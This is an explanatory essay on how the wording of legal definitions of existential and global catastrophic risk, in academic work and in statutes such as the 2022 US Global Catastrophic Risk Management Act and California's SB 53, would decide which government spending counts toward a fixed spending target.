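# How the legal definition of existential risk decides which government spending counts

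## What a legal definition does to a budget

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms humanity worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. Both terms come from academic work on disasters, and scholars still disagree about how large a disaster each one covers. In 2022 the US Congress put them into a statute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, and some writers now argue that governments should spend a fixed share of national income on reducing such risks. A legislature that took this advice would create a spending duty, a legal obligation to spend a set amount or share of income on a defined purpose. The wording of the definition would then determine which budget items count towards the duty.

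No country appears to have enacted such a duty for existential risk. The evidence for how a definition of existential risk would work in a spending law is therefore indirect. It consists of a few legal definitions that legislators wrote for other purposes, some published proposals, and older spending targets for areas such as foreign aid and defence.

### The jobs of a statutory definition

A statutory definition is a passage in a law that fixes what a word means throughout that law, and this meaning can be far from the ordinary one. For example, a contributor to the question-and-answer site Law Stack Exchange quotes a provision, from a textbook by the legal scholar Ruth Sullivan, that defines "fish" to include shellfish, crustaceans and marine mammals, so that a seal legally counts as a fish.

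The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) describes a case decided by a single definition. An employee named Somers had reported suspected breaches of securities law to senior managers at the company Digital Realty, and claimed protection from retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010. The Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, but Somers had told only the company. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Somers because judges must follow a definition written into a statute. It left a little room for exceptions, since in earlier cases it had declined to apply a definition where the result would have clashed with the rest of the scheme Congress had set up.

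A legal definition can do three things. It can set duties, as in the Somers case, where the definition of a whistleblower determines which employees can sue a company directly in federal court and recover double back pay. It can trigger an assessment, as in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires officials to study the risks that meet its definitions. It can also determine which money counts toward meeting a spending duty.

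Changing a legal definition can change how much tax is owed. The Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, describes a dispute over the payroll tax that funds Social Security and Medicare. The tax does not cover the work of students who are enrolled at a school, college or university and regularly attend its classes. For years, teaching hospitals and the Internal Revenue Service disagreed about whether this exempted medical residents, who are doctors in training. The government eventually issued a regulation, effective from April 2005, that excluded anyone who normally works 40 hours a week or more from the exemption. This change to the meaning of "student" changed the hospitals' tax bill, even though the residents' work had stayed the same.

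A definition that is too broad does more harm in a spending duty than in a rule that triggers an assessment. In the assessment rule, it makes officials write a longer report than they needed to, whereas in the spending duty, it may mean that last year's budget already complies and the law does not change spending.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Definitions miss their purpose in two ways. They are over-inclusive when they count spending that legislators did not mean to promote, and under-inclusive when they leave out threats or spending that legislators did mean to cover. The legal philosopher Schauer (1991) illustrates both in *Rules and the Rule of Law* with a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule. The rule is over-inclusive because it shuts out a well-behaved guide dog, which presumably bothers nobody, and under-inclusive because it does not exclude bears or pigs, which would bother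 everybody. A spending definition can also make both mistakes at once, for instance by counting every soldier's pay while leaving out a telescope that searches for asteroids.

Schauer's account also explains why good intentions do not fix such a definition. He calls a rule an "entrenched" generalisation because the people who apply it treat its wording as a reason to act even where it conflicts with the rule's purpose. A finance ministry that counts soldiers' pay because the text allows it is following the law. Schauer adds that narrowing a rule to let in the guide dog seems a smaller assertion of authority than stretching it to keep out the bear, though he warns that this depends on how one views official power. But the government that owes the money usually also reports how much it has spent, so it has little reason to read an over-inclusive definition narrowly.

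Schauer also notes that even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly when enacted can later fit badly in circumstances its drafters could not have imagined. This is close to certain to happen with a definition of existential risk. A list of qualifying threats written in 1926 would have left out climate change, nuclear weapons, bioterrorism and rogue superintelligence. Nobody worried about these a century ago, as Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, points out in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026).

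### Which outcomes, and how close a link

Every spending definition answers two separate questions, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

The severity threshold in a legal definition determines which outcomes the definition covers. It is the size of harm at which an event qualifies. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture sets the threshold very high. It includes human extinction, meaning the complete loss of the species, and lesser catastrophes only if they permanently rule out recovery. Covid-19 killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars but falls well short of that threshold. It would easily meet a definition that required only serious harm worldwide.

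The connection test in a legal definition sets how closely spending must be linked to the outcomes the definition covers in order to count. UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction, applies a fairly strict test when it reports that as little as $2 of every $100 in development aid between 2019 and 2023 went "primarily" to reducing disaster risk. Under that test, an earthquake-resistant school whose main purpose is teaching would presumably be left out of the total, although it may save more lives than some projects that are included. The same office reports that 97% of humanitarian aid in those years paid for emergency response, relief, reconstruction and rehabilitation, and less than 3% for prevention and preparedness. If it had counted all of that aid as "disaster spending", the total would have been more than thirty times the figure for prevention and preparedness, even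 though the spending itself was the same.

An item can pass the severity test and fail the connection test, or the reverse. A sea wall around a single town is closely connected to flooding, but it fails on severity because the flood it guards against is local. An armoured brigade passes on severity, since war between great powers could plausibly end in a nuclear catastrophe that meets any threshold. It may still fail on connection, because it is unclear whether one more brigade makes that war more likely, less likely or neither. Only the connection test can exclude the brigade, because however high the severity threshold is set, the brigade's defenders can point to the worst war imaginable.

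Headline claims about neglect rest on the same unstated choices. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that we spend less on securing our long-term potential than on ice cream. That is plausible if "securing" covers only work aimed directly at existential risk, but false by a wide margin if it also covers the work of the world's defence ministries.

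### Proposals that fix an amount

The case for writing a spending amount into law starts from the suspicion that governments will otherwise spend too little. Leigh's lecture gives several reasons. A country that makes its laboratories safer protects every other country too but pays the whole bill itself, so each government has a motive to wait for the others. Most of the people who would benefit are not yet born and cannot vote. And a minister who prevents a catastrophe has no visible result to point to.

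In November 2020 Hauke Hillebrandt, a researcher who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, posted a proposal titled *Int'l agreements to spend % of GDP on global public goods*. Countries would agree to spend 1% of GDP on reducing global risks, modelled on the long-standing target of 0.7% of national income for foreign aid and NATO's defence target, then 2% of GDP. In a *List of current research projects*, Hillebrandt gives three arguments for such agreements. They are large, they address free riding because each country pays on the understanding that the others will too, and they tie funding to growth, so that if a new technology makes the world both richer and more dangerous, spending on protection also rises.

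The second and third of these depend heavily on the definition. A mutual pledge stops free riding only if countries cannot meet it by relabelling what they already do. A fund that grows with GDP is a good hedge against new technology only if it can pay for work on threats its drafters had never heard of, and not just a fixed list of old dangers.

A reader commenting on the post doubted that governments could find enough to spend the money on. World GDP was then about $80 trillion, so 1% would be about $800 billion a year. The reader took from Hillebrandt's text that around $10 billion would probably be enough for biosecurity, and had trouble thinking of ways to spend on the other global catastrophic risks at scale. This is one person's impression, and ideas tend to appear once there is money for them. But if governments must spend $800 billion a year and can find good uses for only a fraction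 of it, they will look for existing programmes to make up the rest, and will want a definition that counts them.

Hillebrandt chose 1% by analogy with other targets. The Stanford economist Charles Jones used ordinary cost-benefit analysis to try to derive a spending figure for the risk from artificial intelligence alone. His paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), begins with the value that US government agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. This value reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Someone who would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, for example, values a life at $10 million.

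Suppose, next, that AI brings a 1% chance of killing everyone. This is a cautious assumption, since the median estimate in a large survey of AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. One per cent of $10 million is $100,000, so the average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove the risk. That is more than a year's income, as American GDP per person is around $85,000.

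People would not have to pay the $100,000 in a single year. It buys the rest of a life, perhaps 40 years or more, and if the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years, society can spread the cost over that time. Jones estimates the annual cost at 5–10% of income.

That would be the right amount if the money removed the risk entirely, so the last step is to adjust for how well the spending works. Jones has a compact formula for this:

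s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when that spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. At $56,000 of consumption a year, a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones sets η at 0.01, a deliberately low guess, and δ at 1%. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, or roughly 1.8% of GDP.

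The full model, in which the benefit of each extra dollar also shrinks as spending grows, produces much larger numbers. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years under Jones's central assumptions, which are that spending could remove at most half of the risk and that spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Changing one assumption at a time changes the result considerably.

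| Assumption in Jones's model | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP achieves a fifth of the possible reduction | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the true values of the inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges. The average justified spending was 8.1% of GDP. About 65% of the runs justified spending at least 1%, and a third justified none, because the risk was tiny or the spending did too little. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones settled on at least 1% of current US GDP, more than $310 billion a year. He declined to name an exact figure, saying only that it is far more than the present total.

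The inputs to Jones's model are open to dispute, and the one that measures effectiveness is close to a guess, but the weak point for the legal question is that the model treats "mitigation" as a single quantity. All we know about this quantity is that more of it lowers the chance of extinction. Jones doesn't list the programmes that would qualify. An economist doesn't need such a list, but a treasury official does, because a budget consists of salaries, grants and contracts and doesn't show how each affects the chance of extinction.

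The choice of programmes also affects the calculation. In the central case, spending passes the model's test for being worth starting by a factor of three. If it were five times less effective, it would fail, and the best amount to spend on reducing the risk would be zero. So if a law took its percentage from Jones but counted programmes with a fifth of the assumed effect, the calculation would no longer justify the spending. Those programmes might still be worth having for other reasons.

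Hillebrandt and Jones each specify an amount, but its effect depends on which spending counts. If a NATO member spent 2% of GDP on its armed forces and could count all of it, it would have double the spending needed to meet a 1% target for global risk reduction on the day the law took effect. If the definition included only work aimed directly at preventing extinction, the same country might have to build almost the entire programme from nothing.

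## How large a disaster each term covers

Scholars who write about existential risk agree that it includes human extinction but disagree about what else it includes. If a spending law covers only extinction, a government may not be able to count money spent on a seed bank that would help survivors of a nuclear war rebuild. If the law covers any great and lasting loss, the same government might count money spent on promoting democracy abroad. Most definitions of global catastrophic risk are based on a number of deaths, but the published numbers range from 10 million to 5 billion.

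### From extinction to lost value

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) considers a series of definitions and drops or amends each one when it fails in some imagined case. The plainest defines an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. She finds two faults with it. Humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually run down, so the definition has to concern extinction that comes too early. And the end of *Homo sapiens* as a biological species need not be a loss, because our descendants could evolve until biologists would class them as a different species, while living lives as rich as ours.

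Greaves therefore moves to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Because of the word "originating", people who had left a ruined Earth and were thriving on other planets would still count as survivors, while an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for our disappearance.

This version still leaves out disasters that worry researchers about as much as extinction does. A nuclear war or a pandemic could reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence that never rebuilds a technological civilisation. A totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, so that most future people live badly. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the planet can support. Humanity could suffer any of these and still survive as long as it would have otherwise.

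Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This works only if extinction is enormously bad, which she acknowledges some philosophers doubt. On some views about the ethics of creating people, it is unclear that anyone loses by never coming into existence. Other writers hold that animals would be better off without us. People with these views may still regard a permanent worldwide tyranny as a catastrophe, but they would need to compare it with something other than extinction to say how bad it is.

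The simplest definition judges events by their actual results, so an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody could be sure of applying this correctly at the time. If a dictatorship seized the world tomorrow, whether that counted would depend on whether the dictatorship eventually fell, perhaps centuries later. The definition also covers innocent acts. Greaves imagines helping someone across the road, which by a long chain of accidents changes who is born and leads to a permanent tyranny a century later. The help would then count as an existential catastrophe. She thinks a philosopher could accept that result, since nobody could have foreseen it and it gives nobody a reason to stop helping pedestrians. A legislature has less freedom to accept it, because a law that rewards spending must classify the spending before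 the outcome is known.

Greaves rejects fixing the definition by counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, such as the drownings in the 2004 tsunami. Her reason is that almost all the loss from an extinction or a permanent tyranny comes afterward.

She solves this by replacing value with expected value, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. A takeover then counts on the day it happens if it makes a good future unlikely enough.

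Greaves prefers to use evidential probabilities, meaning those that a given person's evidence supports at a given time. It is then hard to say what it means for an event to change them, as a case she calls "Secret lock-in" shows. A dictatorship takes over the world, and people hope to overthrow it. Its technology has already made it permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Later the public finds out. If one updates the probabilities on this news, the expected value of the future drops sharply on the day of the discovery, so the discovery would qualify as an existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather count only the takeover, so she looks at what an event would cause and ignores what it is merely a sign of. Philosophers call this counterfactual imaging.

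The difference between discovering a danger and increasing it matters for spending on detection. Finding an approaching asteroid with a telescope is terrible news, but it doesn't make the asteroid more dangerous. If the law didn't separate the two, a successful search would look like a catastrophe.

In symbols, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V, p) − E(V, p_C) > α × [E(V, p) − E(V, p_X)]

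Here V is the value of the future, p denotes the present probabilities, p_C the probabilities supposing that C happens, and p_X the probabilities supposing that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The left side is the expected value that would be lost if C happened. The bracket on the right is the expected value that would be lost through such an extinction, and α is the fraction of that loss at which C counts as existential. Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

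The choice of α, the share of the future's expected value that must be lost, can determine whether a disaster counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose the future is now worth 100 points and extinction would reduce that to zero. A nuclear war that left civilisation a 40% chance of full recovery, and otherwise a future worth almost nothing, would reduce the expected value by about 60 points. That war would be an existential catastrophe if α were 50% but not if α were 90%. Two ministries could each choose a reasonable α and disagree about whether the law covers that war.

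### What "potential" means

Most of the literature defines existential catastrophe by lost potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, probably the most cited, covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord shortens this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", using "humanity" to mean something as broad as intelligent life from Earth.

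Bostrom has also defined desirable development. According to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024), a critical account of the field, the goal in his typology is a stable state of technological maturity, meaning the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Failing to reach that state, for example because technology permanently plateaus, counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

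Greaves argues that "potential" has no settled meaning. It might mean the best future that is still possible, but almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. She imagines a world dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is as good after the takeover as before it, so under this definition humanity has lost no potential, even though its prospects are much worse. Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. This definition also fails to count the dictatorship as a loss of potential, because a humanity that always acted for the best would not stay under one. The remaining option is to define potential as expected value, and Greaves thinks it would be less confusing to use the term "expected value" instead.

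Her preferred definition adds the condition that the loss of expected value must be permanent as well as large. She adds it because of a deliberately unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could be as bad as extinction, but the disasters researchers fear would make the whole future worse.

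### Dictatorship, collapse and successors

The definitions disagree about three outcomes that a government might spend money to prevent.

| Existential catastrophe is... | Permanent world dictatorship | Collapse without recovery | Successors replace humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction of the human species | No | No | Yes |
| Premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | No | No | No, if the successors are intelligent and sentient |
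| Loss of much of the future's actual value | Yes, if it never falls | Yes | Only if their future turns out far worse than ours would have been |
| Loss of much of the future's expected value | Yes, even with a 1% chance of escape | Yes, if recovery is unlikely enough | Only if their prospects are far worse than ours |
| Loss of the best future still possible | No, while any escape remains | No, while any recovery remains possible | Only if they could never do as well |
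| Failure to reach and keep technological maturity (Bostrom) | Yes, if it blocks or spoils that maturity | Yes | No, and ruling out such a change may itself count |

Permanent dictatorship is the outcome that brings the widest range of spending under the definition. If a law covers it, research on how to stop a small group from seizing power with advanced AI could count, which is presumably what the drafters would have in mind. Spending on election security, the intelligence services and much of foreign policy could also count, since each arguably helps prevent dictatorship.

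Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a collapse of civilization is not existential if humanity ever recovers, even if recovery takes many millennia. They cite Ord's estimates that, over the next hundred years, the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is about 5% and the existential risk from nuclear war is about 1 in 1,000. The risk covered by a law about full-scale nuclear war is therefore fifty times larger than the risk covered by a law about existential catastrophes caused by nuclear war. A court applying the second law would also have no evidence of whether survivors will have recovered in ten thousand years.

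If a statute defines existential risk by the survival of the human species, replacement by enhanced descendants is a disaster that government spending should prevent. But Cremer and Kemp quote Bostrom as holding that permanently closing off any transformation of human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe. The same research into human enhancement could therefore raise existential risk under one statute and lower it under another. If humanity's successors were machines, someone would also have to decide whether they were sentient. Greaves adds that even a takeover by non-sentient AI need not be a catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives.

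### What an official could do with each definition

Human extinction is the easiest of these outcomes for an official or a court to handle, because its meaning is clear and recognising it takes no theory of value. The US Congress used it to define existential risk in the 2022 Act. The hard part is forecasting it, because a court could only rule before an extinction, on whether a threat could plausibly cause one.

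The definition based on actual value is useless for a budget because officials would learn the answer only long after spending the money. The definition based on expected value gives an answer in advance, but an official would need a probability and a value for every broad class of future, along with a figure for α. Public accounts contain nothing like this. The answer would also vary with the person giving it, and Greaves accepts that on the evidential version an event's status is relative to an evaluator and a time. A health ministry and a defence ministry with different evidence could reach opposite conclusions and both be right, which makes the definition unworkable for an audit even if philosophers can accept it.

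Courts have made the vague word "reasonable" workable by deciding thousands of cases about actual conduct, but no such body of cases will build up around the expected value of humanity's future. "Potential" may be a worse term because it sounds familiar. A finance ministry could seriously argue that spending on schools counts because schools develop humanity's long-term potential.

Definitions based on expected value also have trouble excluding spending meant to bring about good outcomes. Greaves discusses the "existential eucatastrophe", a term from Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt for an event that hugely increases the expected value of the future. Her possible examples include the settlement of space. If a development would make the future far better and is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, missing it would remove a large share of the future's current expected value, so work that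 makes the development more likely also reduces existential risk. Greaves suggests a way to avoid this result, since never settling space is arguably the absence of an event rather than an event. But she allows that an event that made settlement much less likely could still count, and a space agency facing cancellation could easily propose one.

Listing the outcomes avoids much of this. Greaves describes the general technique of replacing evaluative words with descriptive ones that pick out the cases people care about. The list may miss something, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the technique to AI and separates three endpoints (human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment) from disasters that people could recover from. It does so because an argument can otherwise shift unnoticed from serious harm to the end of humanity.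 Budget claims can shift in the same way, from protecting a power grid against hackers to preventing the fall of civilisation. An official could check a programme against the three endpoints without a theory of value, but would still have to forecast whether a collapse would be irreversible or disempowerment permanent.

The risk estimates a legislature relies on have to cover the same outcomes as its definition. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe as if it were the chance of extinction. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5%, but the question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. If a legislature adopted an extinction-only definition and used such figures to justify the size of the spending duty, it would be raising money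 for a wider range of outcomes than the law lets it spend on.

### The objection that the ethics come built in

Cremer and Kemp think value-based definitions are not only vague but also rooted in what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that forms of life beyond the present human one are worth exploring. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, including that of people who do not yet exist. Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. Few people accept all three. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes total utilitarianism. They conclude that a small and powerful group has written its own ethics into a term that is presented as representing all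 of humanity.

Under Bostrom's typology, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years, but without major technological progress, would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just like one wiped out by nuclear war this century. Most people would probably find this bizarre. If a spending law used this definition, almost any subsidy for technology would count as protection against stagnation.

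Cremer and Kemp think that leaving the values unstated does not help. Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and only then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential consists of. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can identify the threats to an undefined potential, and that calling a future a dystopia already passes judgement on it. They see an advantage in Bostrom's openness, because critics can argue with a stated commitment to technological maturity, whereas an abstract word such as "value" may carry the same commitment without anyone noticing. Their example is unrecovered collapse. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but someone who cares most about freedom or equality might not see why.

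They propose to fix this by splitting the field. Scientists would study catastrophic risks and extinction risks, and a separate inquiry would cover the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society.

This objection suggests that a legislature should adopt an extinction-only definition, but counting only extinction is a moral choice too. The law would then not cover the permanent enslavement of everyone on Earth, which people of nearly every ethical school would want to prevent. Not quite everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, as Greaves's doubters show. Greaves's definition also doesn't commit anyone to utilitarianism. It allows for losses of value unrelated to well-being, so a reader who values freedom can count its loss. Cremer and Kemp accept that such definitions are neutral in theory but deny that people use them neutrally in practice.

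The better reply is that a legislature can make the ethical choice. Cremer and Kemp want wide deliberation over which futures are worth protecting, and a parliament that debates and votes on a list of outcomes is one recognised way of doing that. They suggest something close to it, saying that an easier first step would be to specify dystopias that most theories of value would reject. A statute that names extinction, unrecovered collapse and permanent worldwide tyranny makes many ethical judgments, but voters can read it and legislators can amend it. This reply doesn't defend a statute with "value" or "potential" in its text. Such a law would leave the ethical choice to whoever compiles the spending figures, and Cremer and Kemp's objection to that seems decisive.

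### How many deaths make a global catastrophe

Global catastrophic risk is defined by the number of deaths, which avoids most of these arguments. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that the term has no single precise definition. The lowest of the well-known academic figures comes from Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who proposed that a disaster that killed 10 million people or caused $10 trillion in losses would be a global catastrophe. They meant this as an example that clearly qualifies and did not set an exact lower limit.

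Most later writers set the threshold far higher. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* mentions events that would kill or seriously harm more than 10% of the human population, but expresses doubt that a precise cut-off is possible or meaningful. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, use two levels. They call a loss of 10% "global decimation", a level with some precedent, and reserve "global catastrophic" for a loss of 25%, which would be unprecedented. Both levels also require severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. Shulman and Thornley set the threshold at 5 billion deaths.

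Two pandemics show how far apart these thresholds are. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for UNDRR, estimates that Covid-19 killed 6–20 million people, around 0.1% of the world's population. For the 1918 influenza, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports estimates of 17.4 million to 100 million deaths, or 1–5% of the world's population at the time.

| Threshold | Deaths needed today | Covid-19 | 1918 influenza |
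|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Yes on size, but no AI model played a part | Yes on size, but no AI model played a part |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million, or $10 trillion in damage | Yes on the higher death estimates | Yes |
| 10% of world population | About 800 million | No | No |
| 25% of world population | About 2 billion | No | No |
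| Shulman and Thornley | 5 billion | No | No |
| Human extinction | Everyone | No | No |

An influenza as deadly as that of 1918 would kill between 80 million and 400 million people in today's population of about 8 billion. Even the higher figure is half the 10% threshold. Stauffer and colleagues call that threshold arbitrary, and Kemp and colleagues say much the same of their own two thresholds. Any threshold would be arbitrary, but one that officials can apply is still useful, as a voting age is.

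The threshold also decides which conflicts count. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a modelling study that estimated over 2 billion deaths from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion from one between Russia and the United States, mostly from famine as smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Work to prevent a war between India and Pakistan would easily qualify at a threshold of 10%, fall almost exactly at the threshold if it were 25%, and not qualify if it were 5 billion deaths. Another team expects much less soot and far milder effects, so whether a programme qualified could depend on which climate model the ministry believed.

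Small changes in a definition's wording can matter as much as its numerical threshold. The Foundation's definition includes events that "kill or seriously harm" people. Schools and workplaces closed across most of the world during Covid-19, so a finance ministry that counted lost schooling or income as serious harm could argue that the pandemic passed the 10% threshold after all. Stauffer and colleagues also report the criticism that the usual definition has no time limit. Without one, a cause that kills 8 million people a year, roughly the toll of tobacco, would qualify because within a century it would kill the equivalent of a tenth of today's population. Anti-smoking campaigns would then count as spending on global catastrophic risk.

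Stauffer and colleagues combine the 10% figure with a test of whether governments and companies, acting together, would be unable to control the disaster. This test is closer to what people fear about such events, but it is also easier to apply too broadly, since almost any disaster that a government handled badly was in some sense out of control.

A death threshold applies to events, so it does not neatly determine which work on risks a spending law covers. Covid-19 fell short of 10%, but that does not exclude pandemic preparedness, because the next pathogen could be far worse, particularly if someone engineered it. Without some requirement about likelihood, any ministry can point to the worst case imaginable, as the defenders of the armoured brigade could. Cremer and Kemp make the same objection to the academic definitions, asking how probable a disaster must be before it counts as a legitimate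 existential risk. They also doubt that anyone knows enough about how societies work to tell which catastrophes would permanently change humanity's course. If they are right, a death threshold at least has the advantage of not requiring that knowledge.

### Why AI laws set the bar so low

Laws that regulate AI companies use similar words for much smaller events. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) regulates the developers of the most advanced AI models. According to a California Assembly analysis, it defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or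 biological weapon. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a draft that set the threshold at more than 100 people.

New York has followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which will take effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to the law firm Davis Polk, amendments brought the Act closer to California's, and both laws require developers to publish frameworks explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act sets no death-toll threshold. It uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and significantly affect the EU market, including through foreseeable harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights.

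These thresholds suit what the laws require. Under SB 53, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. Another firm, O'Melveny, says developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. These requirements are meant to alert the state to problems while they are still small. If the threshold were 800 million deaths, companies would have no incidents to report until it was too late for the state to act.

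The $1 billion figure also has a precedent in US government planning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) takes its lower threshold from the US Strategic National Risk Assessment, which treats a cyberattack against data as a national-level event if it causes losses of $1 billion or more. The playbook raises this to about $1.4 billion to account for inflation, which makes a fixed sum in a statute easier to reach every year. "National-level" is the right description because an event of that size can strain one country's emergency services without affecting the rest of the world.

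The Californian threshold of 50 deaths is about 16 million times lower than the threshold of 10% of the world's population, so a spending duty for global catastrophic risk that used the Californian figures would cover much ordinary government work. Air traffic control, dam inspections, fire brigades, flood defences and rules for chemical plants all prevent single incidents that could kill more than 50 people, and one hurricane can do more than $1 billion in damage, the other Californian threshold. Most rich countries already spend heavily on these things, so the duty might require no new work on pandemics, nuclear war or advanced AI.

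SB 53 avoids this result because it limits the causes of a disaster as well as its size. It counts only incidents in which a frontier model behaves in one of the listed ways. A drafter who copies the number without those limits ends up with a broad definition.

A company that must report incidents would usually prefer that an incident not qualify, so a low threshold works against its interests. A government adding up its own spending benefits from a low threshold because more of that spending qualifies.

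## The definitions in the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 contains what is probably the most developed legal definition of existential risk now in force. The Act takes up a short part of Title 6 of the U.S. Code and makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for assessing the risks it defines. Although nobody has had to use these definitions to decide which spending counts, they show how a definition can change on its way through a legislature and how experts interpret one when no money depends on their interpretation.

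Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the measure as bill S. 4488 in June 2022. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2022) reports adopting an amended text in August. By October the measure was part of a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, and its section headings in the Congressional Record (2022) no longer matched the committee's text. The measure became law as part of the defence bill on 23 December 2022.

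### Three terms of unequal width

The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". "Potential" here means possibility, not the potential that humanity loses in Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. Because the definition covers only extinction, it leaves out permanent dictatorship and a collapse of civilization from which humanity never recovers. It also sets no minimum probability, so an event with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone qualifies, as does one with a one-in-ten chance.

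The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It sets no minimum number of deaths, so its scope depends on what counts as significant. An official could reasonably call Covid-19 a setback at the global scale, although it falls short of most academic thresholds. It is also unclear whether a worldwide financial crisis would count. One weak sign that Congress did not have banks in mind is that the earlier bill, S. 4488, gave the chair of the Federal Reserve a seat on a new risk committee, while the Act omits the Federal Reserve from the list of bodies that must take part in the assessment.

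The Act calls the dangers themselves "global catastrophic and existential threats". Despite its name, this is the widest of the three terms, covering threats that may, "with varying likelihood", lead to "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization". Because of the "or" after "infrastructure", a threat to infrastructure qualifies even if civilisation as a whole is safe. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from an earlier statute, which covers systems and assets so vital to the United States that losing them would badly damage its security, economy or public health, so the failure of the US power grid alone would be enough.

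### From the bill to the Act

S. 4488, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), had stricter wording. A threat had to be able to cause "significant harm or destruction of human civilization at the global scale", or human extinction. Congress then added the clause on infrastructure and removed both "at the global scale" and the mention of extinction.

The Act's definition of existential threats omits extinction, which is odd but harmless because anything that killed everyone would also harm civilisation. The other two changes matter much more, as the table shows. The table also includes a fourth term, "catastrophic incident", which the Act uses for its emergency strategy.

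| Term | Least harm that qualifies | Must the harm be global? | What the term controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Human extinction | Yes, by its nature | Report to Congress |
| Global catastrophic risk | Significant harm or setback to civilisation | Yes | Assessment and report |
| Global catastrophic and existential threats (S. 4488) | Significant harm to civilisation | Yes | Not enacted |
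| Global catastrophic and existential threats (the Act) | Systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure | No | Analysis of specific threats in the report |
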